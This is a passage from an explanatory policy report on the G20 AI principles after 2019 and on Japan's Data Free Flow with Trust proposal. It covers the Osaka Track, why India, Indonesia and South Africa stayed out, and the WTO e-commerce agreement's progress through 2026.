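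Later presidencies kept the principles in place but added little to them. The G20's digital ministers, meeting in Trieste in 2021, annexed examples of policies to help small firms and start-ups adopt AI (G20, 2021). At New Delhi in 2023, the leaders reaffirmed their commitment to the 2019 principles and promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, Deccan Herald reported. The Rio de Janeiro declaration of November 2024 combined that approach with human rights, transparency and accountability, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration*. Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* records that the South African presidency's declaration of 22 November 2025 reaffirmed the principles again. The United States boycotted that summit.

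The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026 and changed the emphasis. In the statement they issued at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September, the G20 (2026) innovation ministers mentioned the AI principles only in a passage on using AI in public services: "We acknowledge the G20's previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles". They called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". They also adopted a new non-binding text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which favours existing sector-specific rules and supports new regulation only where those leave a gap. Both documents refer to "fundamental freedoms" but don't mention human rights or democratic values.

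The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that every G20 nation had endorsed the new principles and that they call for governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, made the claim about unanimous endorsement. However, the text is issued only on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", and President Trump had said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 G20. The claim about new regulatory bodies is inferred from the text's preference for existing regulators, as the text does not mention new ones. The G20 leaders are due to meet in Florida in December 2026.

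The G20 does not appear to have updated its annex when the OECD revised the Recommendation. The first revision, in November 2023, changed the definition of an AI system, which the annex had never contained. The second, in May 2024, added mechanisms for overriding, repairing or retiring a system, and the G20's text still lacks them.

Outside assessment has also been thin. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto lists the human-centred approach to AI as a commitment from Osaka, with the leaders' welcome for the principles in brackets. The group scores only a selection of each summit's commitments, from −1 for failure to +1 for full compliance, so being listed does not mean that members complied.

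### Whether non-binding principles change anything

Some of the doubts came from people who supported the text. Rebecca Keiser of the US National Science Foundation told Science|Business that agreement was important but "the devil is in the details". Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science adviser, called the principles a first step and said their implementation still had to be agreed. The trade unions noted in their assessment of the summit, published by the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), that the leaders' declaration did not go into the specifics, but they still thought the principles worth tracking.

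Later events mostly support the doubters. The 2020 survey collected what governments were doing anyway, and it found the least activity under safety and accountability, where one might have expected the principles to prompt something new. By 2026 the same group of countries could endorse different priorities without repealing or even criticising the 2019 principles.

Defenders reply that non-binding texts supply terms that legislators use later. Think Digital Partners (2019) repeated the OECD's own example, its privacy guidelines. The guidelines' effect on national laws shows that such a text can shape legislation over decades, but it doesn't show that the 2019 principles have done so.

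In 2019 participants in the OECD's meetings disagreed about whether the word "accountable" in the AI principles might expose companies to lawsuits over faulty software. Some thought so, while others replied that the drafters would have written "liable" if they had meant that. The OECD's 2020 report for the G20 supported the second view. It defined accountability as an expectation, ethical or otherwise, that an organisation will ensure its systems work properly and be able to show how, for instance through records or audits. It used "liability" for legal consequences. A government drafting a law could use that distinction whether or not it wanted companies to pay damages.

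The OECD has influenced legislation more clearly than the G20 has. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system in terms very close to the OECD's revised definition, while the G20's 2019 principles included no definitions.

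## What is Data Free Flow with Trust, and why did three G20 members stay out of the Osaka Track?

Every G20 member accepted the AI principles, but India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign a second text Japan had prepared for Osaka, on data and digital trade. That text grew out of a speech Prime Minister Shinzo Abe gave at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019, in which he proposed "Data Free Flow with Trust" (DFFT).

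### The Davos proposal

In the speech, which appears in JapanGov's *The World Economic Forum Annual Meeting and Other Events* (2019), Abe divided data into two groups. He called for governments to keep personal data, intellectual property and national security intelligence "under careful protection", and for anonymous medical, industrial, traffic and other useful data to "see no borders". DFFT was for the second group, which he called "non-personal data". He wanted the G20 summit to start work on the rules through an "Osaka Track" under the World Trade Organization (WTO).

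He did not define trust. In context it seems to mean confidence that sensitive data will stay protected, without which governments would hesitate to let other data leave the country. Sensitive data is hard to separate from other data in practice. Hospital records can be anonymised, but a person with access to other records can sometimes work out whose they are. A car's location history is traffic data, but it also shows where the driver has been.

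Japan's policy already went further than the speech by letting personal data move abroad too, if the governments involved trusted each other's protections. On the day of the speech, Japan and the European Union recognised each other's data protection rules as equivalent, which allowed companies to send personal data between them without special safeguards. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement that took effect in December 2018, requires its members to let businesses transfer data abroad, including personal information, with exceptions for legitimate public policy. Four days before Davos, Abe had told the other members that its provisions on data flows would be "a model for international rules going forward".

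The opposite policy is data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country. Since 2018, India's central bank has required companies to store data on Indian payments in India. At Takamatsu in 2016, the G7 ministers had opposed localisation requirements "that are unjustifiable taking into account legitimate public policy objectives". They also promised to promote privacy and cybersecurity, under the same heading as the free flow of information. The main elements of DFFT were in a G7 text almost three years before Abe named the idea. But the wording allows localisation that a government can justify, and in 2019 Japan faced G20 members that considered theirs justified.

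Japan's texts loosely connect data flows with AI. Abe said at Davos that AI, the Internet of Things and robotics would help to bring about "Society 5.0", the Japanese government's name for a future society built around data. The G20 ministers put DFFT immediately before AI in their Tsukuba statement, and the leaders dealt with both under one heading at Osaka. The Japanese foreign ministry's summary of the summit records that Abe presented DFFT in the session on innovation and, alluding to the G20 AI Principles, stressed that trust was essential in applying AI. There is also a more practical connection, since developers train AI systems on large collections of data, which localisation can make harder to assemble. Abe and the ministers did not make that argument and relied instead on the common theme of trust.

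### Two documents from Osaka

The G20 leaders' declaration is easy to confuse with the *Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy* (2019), which launched the Osaka Track at a separate event on 28 June.

| | Leaders' Declaration | Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Support | All G20 members | 24 signatories: 16 G20 countries, the European Union and seven other countries |
| Cross-border data flows | Benefits and challenges; respect for domestic and international legal frameworks | No mention |
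| DFFT | Mentioned by name | No mention |
| E-commerce talks among some WTO members | The leaders "note" them | The signatories commit themselves to seeking a "high standard agreement" |
| WTO work programme for all members | The leaders reaffirm its importance | No mention |
| AI | The leaders welcome the G20 AI Principles | No mention |

The two rows on the WTO refer to separate processes. All WTO members can take part in the work programme on electronic commerce, which dates from 1998 and operates by consensus. The other is a plurilateral negotiation, meaning one among only some members. Its participants announced it at Davos on 25 January 2019, two days after Abe's speech. By the Osaka summit, 78 WTO members had joined.

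The G20 leaders wrote cautiously that data flows bring productivity and innovation but raise challenges over privacy, data protection, intellectual property and security. Dealing with these challenges, they said, could "further facilitate data free flow and strengthen consumer and business trust". They did not repeat Abe's restriction of free flow to non-personal data. They also called for respect for domestic legal frameworks, which a government could cite to defend a data localisation law.

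*South countries reject "Osaka Track" legitimising e-com pluri-talks* (Kanth, 2019) reports that that wording was a response to concerns raised by China, India and South Africa. Kanth covered the negotiations for a news service published by the Third World Network, a campaign group critical of plurilateral talks, and relied heavily on unnamed participants. The trade ministers had already failed to settle the question at Tsukuba. According to a participant cited in *G20 fail to resolve differences over WTO reform, digital trade* (Kanth, 2019), Japan, the United States, the European Union and Australia could not secure any language there on removing restrictions on data flows or on storing data abroad.

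Accounts differ on how many signed the Osaka Declaration. The Japan Times reported 24 countries, but the signatories were 23 countries and the European Union. The seven countries from outside the G20 are Chile, the Netherlands, Senegal, Singapore, Spain, Thailand and Viet Nam. Kanth's figure of 50 does not match the names on the declaration, but it roughly fits the number of participants in the WTO talks if the European Union is counted as one.

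The signatories of the Osaka Declaration promised only to discuss the potential of data and to negotiate on e-commerce. They did not agree to allow any data to leave their countries, although Abe and the newspaper both described the Osaka Track as a framework for promoting cross-border data flows. The three governments that did not sign had still accepted the phrase "data free flow with trust" in the leaders' declaration.

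This helps explain how China and the United States could both sign. At the launch, President Trump called the free flow of data integral to the success of the American digital economy. President Xi said that countries "must individually manage data with order". China's cybersecurity law already required operators of critical infrastructure to store certain data in China. Palit (2019), in *India ducks Digital Trade Rules at G20*, noted that China wanted more discussion before the e-commerce talks took up data flows and storage. China had joined those talks at the last minute, and the trade lawyer Henry Gao, in *The Joint Statement on E-commerce*, thought it did so to shape the rules from the inside.

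Abe had hoped to give the event more prominence. A senior Japanese official told The Japan Times that Japan had downgraded it to a secondary event to avoid isolating countries that were still undecided.

### Reasons for staying out

At Tsukuba, India's trade minister, Piyush Goyal, argued that every country should have a "sovereign right" to use its data for its own people's benefit, and that supporting free trade did not have to mean supporting the free flow of data. India also had a more immediate interest in protecting its localisation rules, which DFFT could undermine, as Digital Watch's *The G20 Osaka Data Track raises controversy* pointed out.

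The argument about industrial policy concerned what governments might want to do later. Developing countries feared that a plurilateral agreement would deny them "policy space" to build digital industries, Kanth reported. A government, for example, might want foreign ride-hailing companies to keep their trip data in the country and share some of it with local start-ups. This may or may not be a good policy, since local storage can raise costs for those start-ups. But a trade rule against localisation could prevent the government from trying it, and would probably be difficult to renegotiate.

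India and South Africa objected to the process too. They wanted e-commerce rules to come from the 1998 work programme, where any member could withhold its consent. In their view, plurilateral talks let a group of mostly richer countries write rules that others would later face pressure to accept. Goyal asked the G20 to support only rules consistent with the WTO's existing ones. South Africa called for renewed effort in multilateral talks on all subjects, which would include older issues that matter more to poorer countries.

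India and South Africa also wanted to be free to tax digital imports. Since 1998, WTO members had repeatedly agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software. Palit noted that in early June 2019 the two governments argued at the WTO for ending this moratorium.

Indonesia's position was milder. Its officials said in *Indonesia's G20 abstention result of data protection concerns* (Anya, 2019) that Indonesia had abstained and did not oppose the outcome, although Kanth wrote that it had joined the other two in rejecting the Osaka Track because the Track undermined consensus. Agustaviano Sofjan of the foreign ministry said Indonesia had no problem with WTO rules on e-commerce. It objected that the January statement contained no particular commitment to data privacy, and wanted to prevent "countries mastering digital technology" from exploiting Indonesians'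 personal data. Another official, Rizal Affandi Lukman, said the government was still studying cross-border transactions and how to tax them.

Indonesia had no general data protection law at the time, and parliament was considering a bill. Abstaining was a reasonable way to avoid making promises to other governments about rules the country had not yet decided.

### The case for joining

Abe answered the development argument by saying that poorer countries would gain from data flows. At Davos he called data "a great gap buster" that would bring medicine and education to villages in sub-Saharan Africa. At Osaka he argued that digital technology was changing quickly and that rules on data flows and e-commerce were urgent. That argument supports having rules but does not answer Goyal's point about who benefits from the data. A village clinic might get better diagnostic software while most of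 the profit went to the foreign company that trained it.

Palit, an economist at the National University of Singapore, made the more practical argument that joining the Osaka Track did not mean accepting its results, and that other governments worried about the safety of personal data as much as India did. He thought India's digital economy was large enough for it to influence the rules, and that it was giving up that chance by staying out. He also doubted that India spoke for the developing world, since Argentina, Brazil and Viet Nam had signed the declaration and two of Asia's poorest countries, Laos and Myanmar, had joined the WTO talks.

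According to Kanth, China made a similar argument at Tsukuba, where it tried to persuade India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa that they would do better by joining the negotiations. Saudi Arabia signed the Osaka Declaration three weeks later.

### Data flows after Osaka

Japan continued to pursue DFFT in the smaller G7. Under Japan's 2023 presidency, the G7 agreed to set up the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, which brings together governments, companies and experts to work on practical obstacles to data flows. The OECD provides the secretariat and has convened a DFFT expert community. This was a change of method, since the partnership's members cooperate voluntarily and do not negotiate binding rules. Japan has relied on agreements with willing partners for binding rules. Its protocol with the European Union, in force since July 2024, prohibits several forms of data localisation.

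The WTO talks, led by Australia, Japan and Singapore, moved more slowly. The Osaka signatories had hoped for substantial progress by June 2020, but the participants did not publish what they called a "stabilised" text until 26 July 2024. Grieger (2024), writing for the European Parliament's research service, reported that 82 of the 91 participants supported the text.

The text contains no obligation to let data cross borders. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, complained that the text "excluded core provisions relating to data flows, data localization, and source code protection" (CCIA, 2024). Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) made much the same criticism in *Important but modest success as WTO e-commerce negotiations are finalised*.

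The participants reissued the text in March 2026, in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). The text provides more for the "trust" in DFFT than for the "free flow". Article 16 requires each party to have a legal framework protecting the personal data of people who use e-commerce, which is close to what Indonesia had found missing in 2019. Article 25 allows parties to restrict transfers of personal data abroad if their law also provides a generally available way to make such transfers. This condition resembles European Union law, but it applies only to governments that need the exception, and few will because the agreement does not require them to allow data flows. Article 35 allows later negotiations to return to the issues left out.

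The change in the American position largely explains the gap. The United States had been among the strongest advocates of rules on data flows, but in October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for the proposals on data flows, localisation and source code, saying it wanted policy space for domestic debates about regulating technology. Washington was thinking of its own large technology companies, whereas developing countries had used the phrase "policy space" in 2019 with regard to industries they hoped to build.

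The United States did not support the 2024 text either, and wanted stronger security exceptions, according to WITA's *WTO Members Seal Plurilateral E-Commerce Deal*. The Trump administration also stayed out. Its objections included the exceptions for security and personal data protection, according to Kanth's *MC14* (2026), a report from the WTO's fourteenth ministerial conference in Yaoundé.

At that conference 66 members, counting the European Union as 27, adopted interim arrangements to apply the agreement among themselves. They had twice failed to get it added to the WTO's rules, which requires consensus. The participants listed in the declaration do not include India, Indonesia or South Africa. They also do not include ten signatories of the Osaka Declaration: Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Thailand, Turkey, the United States and Viet Nam.

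Japan has emphasised a different achievement, the agreement's "permanent prohibition" on customs duties for electronic transmissions, which METI's *Interim Arrangements for the WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce Adopted* (2026) called an extremely significant commercial outcome. The parties will review the ban in its fifth year. The ban may matter more now because the general moratorium has lapsed, and the WTO's General Council reached no decision on the moratorium in October 2026, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

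Palit was right that participants could reject the result, as the United States did. But he underestimated the influence India kept by staying out, because it could still help keep the agreement out of the WTO's rules. In July 2026 India asked on what institutional basis the interim arrangements were operating. Pakistan, Brazil and the United States also raised doubts, though Pakistan said it had no problem with the substance. The American delegation said that the agreement was "not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). India has not had to give up its localisation rules, more because the United States reversed its position and the participants disagreed than because India stayed out.

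The agreement is not yet in force. It needs 45 acceptances, and the European Union's will count as 27. By July 2026 it had 67 participants. They discussed bringing it into force by mid-2027, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. Ziegler (2026) reported in *WTO: New agreement on digital trade* that Switzerland's consultation on the agreement runs until 28 January 2027.
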